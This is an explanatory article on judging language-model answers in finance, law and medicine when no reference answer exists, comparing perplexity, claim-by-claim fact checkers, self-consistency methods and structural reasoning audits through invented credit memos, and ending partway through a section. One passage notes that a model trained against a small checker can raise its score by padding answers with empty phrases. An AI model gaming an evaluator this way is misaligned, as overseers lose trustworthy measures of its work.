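# Evaluating language-model answers in finance, law and medicine without reference answers: structural audits compared with factual and fluency metrics

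## What does it mean to evaluate an answer when no correct answer is on file?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Banks, law firms and hospitals use these models to draft work that a trained professional would otherwise write, such as a report on whether a borrower can carry another loan, a memo on a client's legal position, or a recommendation on a patient's treatment. Evaluating a draft means deciding whether anyone should rely on it. One way to do this is to compare it with a reference answer, which people have already accepted as correct (machine-learning papers often call it the ground truth). In much professional work, no reference answer exists when the draft arrives. Researchers call a check reference-free if it doesn't need one.

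Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains*, treat finance, healthcare and law together because all three require long professional training, rely on confidential data, and carry high legal risk under strict regulation. In medicine, at least, these models are already in routine use. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI search service for clinicians, for clinical queries and 15.6% used ChatGPT.

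Evaluators usually have to judge a whole document. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos from company filings. Each memo had about a thousand words and a table of figures. Memos contained 48 to 63 separate claims on average, depending on the system. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, gave a model 40 real cases from paediatric urology and asked for the next best clinical step and the reasons for it. An answer's trace is the written steps that lead to it. For an agent, a model that also acts through software tools, the trace includes its actions.

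The trace needs checking even when the conclusion is right. In *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions under written rules, three senior legal professionals reviewed a sample of model responses. Of the 576 responses that reached the correct decision, 236 (41%) gave an incomplete justification. A lawyer or loan officer who later had to defend one of those 236 decisions would have trouble doing so with the justification given.

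### Why the reference answer is missing

There are four separate reasons, and a given task can suffer from several at once.

Sometimes the correct answer depends on future events. A credit report is partly a forecast that the borrower will repay, and the bank may wait years to find out. Even then, a single default does not prove the approval wrong, since any sound lending policy accepts some defaults. Claims about the future are also hard to check against documents. Luo and colleagues checked every claim in a memo against the filings for that memo's quarter. They noticed that a claim about later events could be labelled "unverified" when "refuted" would have been fairer, because no sentence in the filings contradicted it. This could happen even if the memo's whole outlook depended on the claim.

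Where competent experts disagree, waiting will not produce a single correct answer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, collected valuation workbooks that practising analysts had built for 65 companies, with two or three analysts per company, and graded each workbook as though a colleague's were the answer key. The score was the share of stated quantities, nine at most, that fell within a set tolerance, such as 10% for the implied share price. The median score was 0.33. Even with every tolerance quadrupled, a third of the comparisons scored below 0.70. Analysts agreed most on what they could look up. The risk-free interest rate matched in 66% of comparisons, while the company's overall discount rate, which depends on several judgements, matched in 13%. So even when experts disagree, a document usually has some parts with a correct answer, such as whether the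 balance sheet balances. Lu and colleagues check those parts exactly and use ranges from professional practice for the judgements.

Physicians also disagree when they grade answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 22.5% of 29,511 cases in HealthBench, a dataset in which physicians marked whether a model's response met a stated criterion. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in marks, so differences in strictness were not the main cause. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question made the odds of disagreement about two and a half times as high, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving graders a fuller case may therefore remove some of the disagreement, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variance.

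In law, agreement between graders is usually measured with kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In *LegalScope* (2026), two practising Chinese lawyers scored the same answers on real cases and reached weighted kappas between 0.56 and 0.68. *SoK* (2026), a review of how researchers grade open legal answers, lists a kappa of 0.64 between attorneys on an American legal research test. Graders can disagree even when they have a reference answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human graders of Thai bar-exam essays had the same model answer and gave one essay 0, 3 and 4. Salinas et al. (2026) used no answer key and instead had contract-law instructors read pairs of answers blind and choose the one they would rather give a student.

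Other questions have an answer that experts would agree on, but collecting it would take too much of their time. The cancer registry of British Columbia wanted to know whether a language model sorted pathology reports as well as its own experts, to within two percentage points. Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, calculated that experts would have to read 1,506 reports. At the allotted minute per report, answering that one yes-or-no question takes 25 hours, and the registry now spreads such an audit over twelve monthly batches. The audit was worth the time, because a model that had classified 98% of reportable tumours correctly in testing classified only 85% correctly in use. But the reports contain identifiable patient data, so the registry does not publish them for others to test on.

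Longer documents take far more time. Thomson Reuters (2026) estimates that its legal benchmark, a few hundred tasks with attorney-written answers, took over 15,000 hours of practitioner and engineering time.

In the remaining case, a reference answer exists but is wrong. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of whether models can compute medical risk scores from patient notes. An earlier language model had helped produce its labels. At least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. Grading against them understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

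In a tax example from *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026), the program that produced the reference answers skipped the form's instruction to enter zero wherever a subtraction came out negative. In one case the reference answer was a refund of 387 dollars, but the form as written gives 703 dollars owed, so a model that followed the form was marked wrong. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of 300 reference answers. Errors like these also spread because benchmark builders copy labels, including the mistakes, from older benchmarks (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 2026).

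In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) found that the reference answers in a finance test scored lower for faithfulness than the answers from the models being tested. Six models answered questions about financial documents. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) split each answer into claims and labelled each one against the supplied document. Faithfulness was the share of claims labelled supported or ambiguous. Caillaut and colleagues graded the reference answers the same way. All six models scored higher than the references, by 0.14 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.82 to 0.90, so the references scored roughly 0.7. The researchers concluded that the references contained more hallucination (statements without a basis in the source) than the models' answers did, and said they no longer trusted scores based on the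 references.

That conclusion looks a little too strong. In one of Caillaut and colleagues' own examples, the judge scored the bare answer "5,641" at 0.20 and a full sentence containing the figure 9,108 at 1.00. Both figures appear in the document, and the extract does not show which year each belongs to. Caillaut and colleagues attribute the low score to terseness, but the reference answer was just as terse, so an unknown part of the 0.14 to 0.21 may reflect brevity. Either way, agreement with those references is weak evidence of a model's quality.

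### Two faulty credit memos

An invented case helps show what different checks catch. An applicant's file lists an income of 48,000 a year, existing debt payments of 1,100 a month and a new loan that would cost 400 a month. The bank caps debt payments at 35% of income. Two models each write a memo recommending approval.

| | Correct working | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,800 |
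| Monthly debt payments counted | 1,500 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Payments as a share of income | 37.5% | 27.5% | 25.9% |
| Decision under the 35% limit | Decline | Approve | Approve |

Every figure in Memo A is true, including the 27.5% of the applicant's income that goes to existing debts, but the memo leaves out the new loan. This fault is an omission, meaning that the answer lacks a fact or step it needs. Qian and Ge (2026) construct a similar example in *From Output Quality to Auditability*. An AI research agent correctly reports a score of 58.1 against an earlier 52.3, but the scores don't support the claimed improvement because they come from different versions of the test. A reviewer who reruns the new method confirms the 58.1 and misses the flaw.

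Memo B takes every step in the right order but starts from a misread income, which is a common sort of error. Among the claims that Luo and colleagues found to contradict the filings, 61% to 88% had wrong numerical values, depending on the system. That count covers only the claims a memo makes, so it can't include a plain omission like memo A's.

### Three kinds of check

A fluency metric scores how natural or probable a text is. Memos A and B could both be well written, since neither fault would affect the prose. *LegalScope* describes the same problem in its error analysis of models' answers on real cases. The answers cited plausible rules in fluent language, but their conclusions rested on an over-broad rule, a missing condition or facts absent from the case.

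A factual metric, such as faithfulness as Caillaut and colleagues compute it, measures how many of an answer's claims are supported by a source document. The source is whatever the answer is supposed to rest on, such as a patient record, a statute or the loan file. It differs from a reference answer because the loan file, for example, contains the income and debts but not the correct decision. A factual metric should detect the error in memo B, because the income of 5,800 contradicts the file. It should find no errors in memo A's figures.

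A structural audit checks whether earlier statements in an answer or trace support later ones, whether any two conflict, and whether a required step is missing. It does not check whether each claim is true. Kohli and colleagues state that if an early premise is false and the rest follows coherently from it, as is the case in memo B, their audit may pass the rest. They also warn that a statement that fails the audit may be true and merely lack support in the text.

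The fault in Memo A is hard to classify. The step from "27.5%" to "under the limit, approve" is valid on its own, so an audit that checked only how the memo's sentences connect could miss the fault. Catching it requires knowing that the calculation must include the new payment, a requirement that comes from the bank's procedure. Working checklists tend to mix the kinds of check. For example, the criteria for credit analyses in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) require that inputs, calculations and results agree with one another, that the analysis cover liquidity and debt maturities, and that important figures have identifiable sources.

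### Counting what a check catches

Comparing such different checks takes a common scale. Suppose that a bank runs one of them on 200 memos, of which 50 are faulty.

| | Faulty memos | Sound memos |
|---|---|---|
| Check raises a flag | 30 | 30 |
| Check raises no flag | 20 | 120 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the check flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags, here 30 of 150, or 20%. Discrimination is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 40 percentage points. A check that flagged memos at random would flag faulty and sound ones at the same rate and score zero. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a check that never flags anything would be right about 150 of the 200 memos, the same number as the check in the table.

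Published results often need converting into detection and false-alarm rates, which can change how methods compare. Kohli and colleagues report how many sound segments of the urology traces each method accepted and how many problematic ones it rejected. When they asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to judge segments directly, it detected 21% of the problematic ones with 5% false alarms. The same model as a component of their structural audit gave 64% detection and 47.5% false alarms. Their summary score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for sound segments and the rejection rate for problematic ones, rises from 0.34 to 0.58. Discrimination, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, rises only from 16 points to about 17. The audit caught three times as many faults but raised more than nine times as many false alarms. Whether that is progress depends on how the harm from missed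 faults compares with the physician time spent checking false alarms.

Discrimination also doesn't account for how rare faults are. If only 20 memos in 1,000 were faulty, the check in the table would flag 12 of them along with 196 sound ones, so only about one flagged memo in seventeen would be faulty.

Error rates also depend on whether the evaluator counts claims or memos, so a rate per claim can't be compared directly with a rate per memo. Luo and colleagues found that official filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of claims, yet 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim, because each memo made dozens of claims. If errors were independent, the system with the 1.77% rate and 63 claims per memo would have had errors in about two-thirds of its memos. The actual share was 37%, because the errors were clustered, with an average of three in each affected memo.

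Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which items are faulty, so a smaller version of the missing-reference problem remains. Researchers either have experts label a modest sample or use fault injection, which means putting a known error into sound work to see whether a check finds it. Expert labels can't fully solve the problem because they are incomplete too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), on errors in medical text, shows that a checker can look poor merely because annotators overlooked real errors, since each one the checker finds is counted as a false alarm.

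## What do fluency, factual and consistency metrics measure, and which errors do they miss?

A language model gives a probability to every token it writes, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Perplexity, the usual fluency metric, turns those probabilities into one number. For an answer of T tokens written in response to a prompt x, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

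where the sum runs over all T tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to token yₜ after the prompt and everything before it. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/16, and the perplexity is the cube root of 16, about 2.5. It is as though the model had picked each token from two or three equally likely candidates. Low perplexity means predictable text.

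Some researchers use perplexity as a rough test of correctness, on the theory that a model spreads its probability over more candidate tokens when it is about to make an error. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on five open-weight models and six benchmarks with known answers, covering maths, reasoning, general knowledge and reading. With the threshold set so that 95% of correct answers passed, a false-alarm rate of 5%, perplexity detected 20% of the wrong answers in maths and 8% to 10% in the other three areas. Discrimination, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is therefore about 15 points in maths and 3 to 5 points elsewhere.

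Those were small models (up to 14 billion parameters) answering exam-style questions. The signal is probably even weaker in a long professional document, because perplexity averages over every token. If one figure in a memo of 1,000 tokens had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9, the memo's perplexity would rise by less than 1%. The misread income in memo B would therefore barely change its perplexity, and memo A contains no wrong figure.

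The overlap scores ROUGE and BLEU count the words and short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. BERTScore compares vectors, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent each word in context, so it can match "doctor" with "physician". All three scores require a reference answer, so they can't be used when none exists.

Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU are poor guides to correctness even when a reference exists. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) compared several metrics with the marks that American legal experts gave to model answers. ROUGE correlated with the experts' marks at 0.11 and BLEU at 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which ROUGE sometimes gave the higher score to the summary with more errors. This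 can happen because a wrong answer can share nearly all its words with a correct one, as when a credit memo that should end in "decline" ends in "approve".

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Memo B shows how a factual metric works, step by step.

A language model first splits the memo into claims that each state one thing. Memo B yields four: the applicant earns 5,800 a month, debt payments including the new loan come to 1,500 a month, these payments are 25.9% of income, and 25.9% is under the bank's limit. A search step then finds the passages in the loan file that are relevant to each claim. For the first claim, the search should return the line that gives an income of 48,000 a year.

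Next comes the entailment test. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and natural language inference is the task of detecting this relation by machine. An income of 48,000 a year entails 4,000 a month and contradicts 5,800. The last step computes precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims made. The file supports the claim about payments, and 25.9% is indeed under the 35% limit, so memo B scores 2 out of 4. (The claim that payments take 25.9% of income fails only if the checker can do the division. The income claim fails regardless.)

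Memo A scores 4 out of 4 because all its figures are true and 27.5% is less than 35%. This score depends a little on wording. If the memo had described 1,100 as the applicant's total payments after the new loan, that sentence would have been false and the checker could have flagged it.

Min and colleagues popularized the procedure in 2023 with FActScore, which split generated text into "atomic facts" and scored each one against a knowledge base. In their review of detection methods in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out that this works only where a suitable body of reference text exists, which rules out most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting. For example, a loan file can be used to check a claim about an applicant's income, but not a prediction that the applicant will repay.

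Entailment metrics can also wrongly flag correct figures that have to be calculated from the source, which are common in finance and medicine. SummaC, an early entailment metric that Gharsallah and colleagues describe, scores every sentence of a summary against every sentence of the source, keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. The correct figure of 37.5% has to be calculated from three lines of the loan file, and no single line entails it, so a metric of this design could easily raise a false alarm on the correct memo.

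Checking claims used to be expensive because each claim required a call to a large model. MiniCheck, published in 2024, is a 770-million-parameter checker trained on synthetic errors. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, it matched the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on a standard benchmark at roughly 1/400 of the cost.

In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) compared newer checkers on six benchmarks in which people had marked whether a document supported each claim. They also trained their own checker, InFi-Checker, on documents with planted errors. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims, even if one kind is more common. The benchmarks include REVEAL and ExpertQA, and ExpertQA's questions come from specialists in many professions.

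| Checker | Average of six benchmarks | REVEAL | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (general model) | 85.9 | 93.7 | 75.9 |
| o3 (general model) | 84.8 | 92.2 | 79.6 |
| InFi-Checker (8 billion parameters) | 83.7 | 90.0 | 75.7 |
| MiniCheck | 81.4 | 91.0 | 72.9 |

The choice of checker matters less here than the material. GPT-5 beat MiniCheck by 4.5 points on average, while all four checkers scored at least 12 points lower on ExpertQA than on REVEAL. ExpertQA, the closest of the six datasets to professional work, was the hardest for all four. The two general models date from 2025 and their successors may do better, but a bank or hospital would still want to test a checker on its own documents before relying on its average score.

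Gharsallah and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to a text raised its scores from MiniCheck and a similar small checker. Large models prompted to do the same job were less susceptible. If a developer trains a model to score well on a small checker, the model can easily improve its score by padding its answers.

### Why precision cannot reveal an omission

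Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct, so it does not account for omissions. To find omissions, an evaluator needs a list of what the answer should contain. Recall is the share of that list that the answer covers.

Rewriting is the one task where the source document itself supplies the list of required facts, because the new version should keep everything. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had small open-weight models rewrite real hospital notes. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 to split both versions of a sample of notes into atomic facts. Precision was the share of facts in the new note that the original entailed, and recall was the share of facts in the original that the new note entailed.

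| Model and task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all sampled notes | 0.903 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1, notes over 2,000 words | 0.904 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1, long notes rewritten in pieces | 0.868 | 0.794 |
| Mistral, all sampled notes | 0.972 | 0.812 |
| Mistral, notes over 2,000 words | 0.959 | 0.719 |
| Mistral, long notes rewritten in pieces | 0.938 | 0.779 |

On long notes, Llama lost more than two-thirds of the original facts while its precision stayed at 0.90, so a hospital that tracked only precision would have missed the loss. Feeding the model about 150 words at a time recovered most of the facts, but precision fell because the model sometimes filled in context it couldn't see.

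The fact-checking sample was small, and one family of models did all the splitting and judging, so the figures are only approximate. But a separate experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained prediction models on the rewritten notes and compared them with models trained on the originals. The models trained on rewritten notes predicted death in hospital and readmission about as well, but were 4% to 10% worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on fine detail.

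Most of a loan file doesn't belong in a credit memo, so someone has to decide what does. In DeCE (decomposed criteria-based evaluation), a method Yu and colleagues built for legal answers, attorneys decide what an answer should include. Attorney editors wrote 224 questions on American state and federal law, each with a reference answer divided into required and merely helpful information. To measure recall, a language model turns the required information into a checklist and marks which items the tested answer satisfies. In a separate pass to measure precision, it splits the tested answer into elements and checks each against the whole reference answer.

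In their worked example, the question concerns the expert affidavits that Minnesota demands in medical malpractice cases. The reference answer supported four of the six elements in the model's answer, so precision was 0.67. The model's answer met three of the four required items, so recall was 0.75. Yu and colleagues combine the two with a formula that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

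which comes to 0.73 here.

DeCE's F2 scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts' scores. The correlation was 0.35 for an LLM judge that read the same reference answer and gave a single mark from 0 to 4, and 0.38 for RAGChecker, which also compares claims but treats them all as equally important. The comparison somewhat favours DeCE, because the experts also marked criteria and factual elements separately, while the LLM judge gave only one mark. Only one expert marked each answer, so it is unknown how closely two experts would have agreed. *Thomson* (2026), a later report from DeCE's developers, still presents DeCE as their way of judging legal answers and repeats the 0.78 and 0.35 figures.

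The checklist was fairly reliable. Experts reviewed all 979 items that the language model had extracted, reworded about 12%, removed 0.7% and added 2% that it had missed. Precision was less reliable. The two models with the best recall had a median precision of only about 0.42. Yu and colleagues explain that a legal question often has valid citations that the reference answer doesn't list, and DeCE counts each of those as an error. A low precision score here may therefore reflect a short reference answer as much as a bad model.

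*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a way to compute recall without a reference answer. An LLM judge splits a legal answer into self-contained units, labels each one, and adds a unit marked "missing" for each important point the answer should have contained. Recall is the number of correct units divided by the number of correct and missing units combined. The list of required content therefore comes from the judge, and how reliably LLM judges detect omissions is a separate question.

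Memo A gets full marks on both precision and recall unless the list includes "adds the new loan's payment to existing debts", an item the memo fails however accurate its other figures are.

### Errors in how facts connect

An answer can also state true facts but get the connection between them wrong. A legal memo might cite two real cases but say the wrong one overruled the other. Checking that each case exists would not reveal the mistake.

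Bai and colleagues tested for this kind of error, among others, with their own benchmark of 519 passages. Most passages contain a planted error, and a checker has to name its type or say there is none. For one type, they took two events that the source links by cause or time and reversed the direction of the link. With no worked example in the prompt, o3 and GPT-4.1 identified none of the reversed links, GPT-5 identified 17%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2 identified 27% each. The two versions of InFi-Checker, which were trained on errors of the same design, identified 87% and 89%.

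Those percentages count only errors that were named correctly, so a model may have detected an error but misnamed it. The sound passages avoid this ambiguity. GPT-5 had a false-alarm rate of 59% on them, although it had the best average on the six ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4o, an older model, had a false-alarm rate of 15%. Bai and colleagues also scored their checkers on whether a passage contained any error, and the best result converts to a discrimination of 87 points. That is very high, but the test errors were made the same way as the training errors.

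Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, calls these faults structural hallucination, meaning a mismatch between the relations in a generated text and those in a documented source. It can occur even when each statement looks plausible alone. In a test on citation networks, he took 50 publications on COVID-19 and the 638 records of later works citing them, and asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list up to 20 citing works for each publication. The model returned 53 works in total, for 14 of the publications. None matched a real citing record, so recall was 0 out of 638.

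The zero is less informative than it looks because the model had to answer from memory, and at least one of the citing papers carries a 2025 manuscript number, while the model's training data stop in 2024. A lawyer's assistant with a search tool would not have to rely on memory. In another of Boudourides's tests, the model filled in records for 1,527 nineteenth-century philosophers, and 40% of the countries of citizenship and 90% of the claimed influences could not be confirmed in two public databases. This fits the idea that relations are harder than simple attributes, but the databases also have gaps. For example, the model named Hegel and Kant as influences on Kuno Fischer, a historian of philosophy who wrote extensively about both men. Both answers counted as errors because that field was empty in the database. Boudourides warns that an unmatched value is not necessarily false.

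His method needs a documented network for comparison, just as DeCE needs a reference answer. A structural audit needs neither, because it checks how the claims inside one answer support one another.

### A test with deliberately altered answers

Correlation with experts shows whether a metric ranks answers roughly as people do, but not whether it responds to a known error. Gharsallah and colleagues tested this by fault injection, which means adding errors deliberately. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an accepted answer drawn from Wikipedia, and had a language model produce five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase. For the others, the program identified names, dates, quantities and other factual details, ranked them by importance, divided them into groups and altered one more group in each successive version.

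One of their examples begins with a correct account of American independence. Successive versions change the Declaration's date to August 5, 1776, then the year to 1781, then the federal holiday to an unofficial event, and finally British rule to Spanish rule. Every version is fluent, so a fluency metric would be of little help in detecting these errors.

A good metric should score each version lower than the one before. Gharsallah and colleagues measured this with Pearson correlation, which is strongest when the scores fall in a straight line, and with Kendall's tau, which depends only on their order. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table omits the minus signs.

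| Method | Pearson | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges (six open-weight models) | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| RAGAS claim checker with GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Open-weight model to split claims, separate entailment model to test them | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, scores factual correctness by splitting both the answer and the reference answer into claims and comparing them. Ties aside, a Kendall's tau of 0.95 means that about 97 or 98 of every 100 pairs were ranked in the right order, and 0.70 means 85. The judges also had the reference answer, so the claim checkers' advantage probably comes from checking the answer piece by piece. Model size mattered much less, as the claim-splitting method did about as well with a model of 12 billion parameters as with one of 70 billion.

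The Pearson figures slightly exaggerate the advantage. The procedure spread the changes evenly and left roughly a fifth of the facts intact in the last version, so its design should make the score of a metric that counts correct claims fall in a nearly straight line. Kendall's tau is the fairer comparison, and on it the best judge (0.86) was not so far behind. The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper and used small open-weight judges, so they are weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do as judges.

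For finance, law and medicine, the test's more serious limit is that every alteration replaced a stated fact with a wrong one, as in memo B, and none simply removed a fact, as in memo A. A replacement lowers both precision and recall, because the answer gains a false claim and loses a true one. Even a metric that ignored omissions could therefore do well on this test. Every method tested also compared the answer with an accepted one, which the bank doesn't have.

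### Comparing a model's answers with one another

An evaluator who has neither a reference answer nor a useful source can still ask the model the same question again. Language models choose each token partly at random, so repeated answers to the same question can differ. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, checks each statement in an answer against several new answers to the same prompt. If memo B gives an income of 5,800 and six out of ten new memos give a different income, the statement is suspect.

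Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, measures the spread of the whole set. It first groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each entails the other. In its simplest form, the score is then

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose that ten requests for the applicant's income produce "4,000 a month" three times, "48,000 a year" three times and "5,800 a month" four times. The first two mean the same, so there are two groups with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and H is 0.67. Counting the three wordings separately would give 1.09 and overstate the disagreement. If all ten answers agreed, H would be zero.

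It would also be zero if all ten gave 5,800. Müller and colleagues state that both methods detect inconsistency, so they miss a mistake that the model makes every time. The kind of mistake doesn't matter. If the model forgot the new loan in only four of ten attempts, the ten memos would split between 27.5% and 37.5%, and the omission in memo A would show up. If it forgot the loan every time, all ten memos would give 27.5% and neither method would detect the omission.

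The available figures suggest that agreement among sampled answers is often misleading. Miao and colleagues did not test SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy, but they tested two related methods that draw several answers. One averages uncertainty over the answers, and the other, EigenScore, measures how closely the model's internal representations of them agree. With false alarms at 5%, averaging uncertainty detected 22% of wrong answers in maths and 10% to 11% in the other areas, hardly better than plain perplexity. EigenScore detected 8% to 9%. Their own method, Circe, uses the model's internal activity during a single answer and detected 36% in maths and 14% in general knowledge. Circe needs some questions with known answers to set its weights, and it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models usually don't give.

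There is some evidence that choosing between models by their consistency can favor the worse model. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten leading models agreed with themselves across roles. For example, a model might write an explanation that was meant to be valid and then, in a fresh request, judge whether it was. Twelve such tests gave each model a consistency score. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these scores with how often each model repeated mistakes from a collection of clinical errors confirmed by physicians.

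The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after an adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions (p = 0.036). This is suggestive at best, because the study covered only ten models and had no experiment to separate cause from coincidence. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict how often the model went wrong on it (p = 0.66). These results count against choosing the most consistent model on the assumption that it is the safest, but they give no reason to distrust a particular answer because the model is consistent. The link across models weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test of whether a model would write and then endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. They compare this with a common failure in triage, where a model gives broadly sensible advice but omits the warning signs that should send a patient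 to hospital.

Asking the same question repeatedly is only one way to compare answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ask different questions whose correct answers must stand in a known relation. In their notation, if the inputs satisfy a relation P, then the correct answers must satisfy a relation Q, and a consistent model f obeys

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

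One of their examples is a forecast that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. The same forecaster must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team can win without doing so. If the forecaster says 40%, anyone can tell before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one. Since every violation of a strict rule proves an error somewhere, the check never flags a pair in which both forecasts are right. The share of errors it detects is unknown, because a model can obey every rule and still be wrong.

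The tests covered three kinds of judgement that are hard to grade, including forecasting and legal decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible. When deciding on bail, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant it after crimes were added to the suspect's record. Those models are long obsolete, but the same rules would apply to new ones.

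Chess gives a better idea of what happens as a system gets stronger. Leela Chess Zero plays far above human level and rates each position from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't affect the outcome, so the rating should stay the same. Among 200,000 such positions, it shifted by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the program search eight times as many moves reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A method designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. If language models in finance, law and medicine follow the same pattern, failures will become rarer but won't disappear, and evaluators will have to look for them deliberately.

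Fluri and colleagues' method can be applied to the two credit memos. A larger new loan payment must raise the share of income that goes to debt, so an evaluator could change the new payment in the file from 400 a month to 900, keep everything else the same and ask for a second memo. The correct share rises from 37.5% to 50%. A model that always leaves out the new loan, as in memo A, reports 27.5% both times and fails the test. A model that always misreads the income as 5,800, as in memo B, passes because its reported share rises from 25.9% to 34.5%, and its second memo still recommends approval. The test therefore catches the error in memo A but misses the one in memo B, the reverse of claim checking. It catches the error in memo A only because whoever wrote the rule already knew that the new payment belongs in the calculation.

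## How can a program check whether each claim in an answer is supported?

The checks described so far compare an answer with something outside it, such as a source document or another answer from the same model. A structural audit uses only the answer itself and tests whether each claim follows from the claims before it.

The first automatic versions mostly looked for contradictions. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, built 18 scores for step-by-step reasoning, many of which need no reference answer. For one of them, an entailment model takes every pair of steps and estimates the probability that they contradict each other:

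self-consistency = 1 − (highest contradiction probability of any pair)

Because the formula uses the highest probability, a single contradiction results in a low score, however many sound steps the answer contains. But neither memo A nor memo B contradicts itself, so both would score well. ROSCOE also has a score for missing steps, which might suit memo A, but that score requires a reference answer.

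A claim can be unsupported without contradicting anything, so *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) tests for support as well as contradiction. It splits a sentence such as "payments are 1,100 and income is 4,000, so payments take 27.5% of income" into two premises and a conclusion, then estimates how likely it is that the premises entail the conclusion. Prasad and colleagues planted errors in chains of deductive reasoning and measured how well each test separated faulty chains from sound ones, using Somers' D, a rank correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect separation. The results suggest that an audit needs both tests, since each was better at detecting one kind of error. On invented statements, the support test scored 0.71 and the contradiction test only 0.14. On statements turned into their opposites, the contradiction test did slightly better (0.90 against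 0.84).

Errors that models make on their own are much harder to detect than planted ones. On school maths solutions in which people had marked the errors, the best ReCEval score had a correlation of 0.25 with logical errors, compared with 0.22 for ROSCOE. Golovneva and colleagues found that no single threshold works for every dataset. One that caught repeated steps in one dataset would have flagged nearly all the sound reasoning chains in another.

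ROSCOE and ReCEval don't identify which earlier steps a later one depends on. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had a model list the premises of each step and then judge the step from those premises alone. They call a step an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but rests on an earlier mistake. Memo B's figure of 25.9% is an example, since 1,500 does equal 25.9% of 5,800.

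The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on wrong solutions to school maths problems. Each figure is the share of steps the model labelled correctly.

| Kind of step | Whole solution in view | Only the premises in view |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 97% | 89% |
| Contains its own error | 61% | 75% |
| Accumulation error | 12% | 58% |

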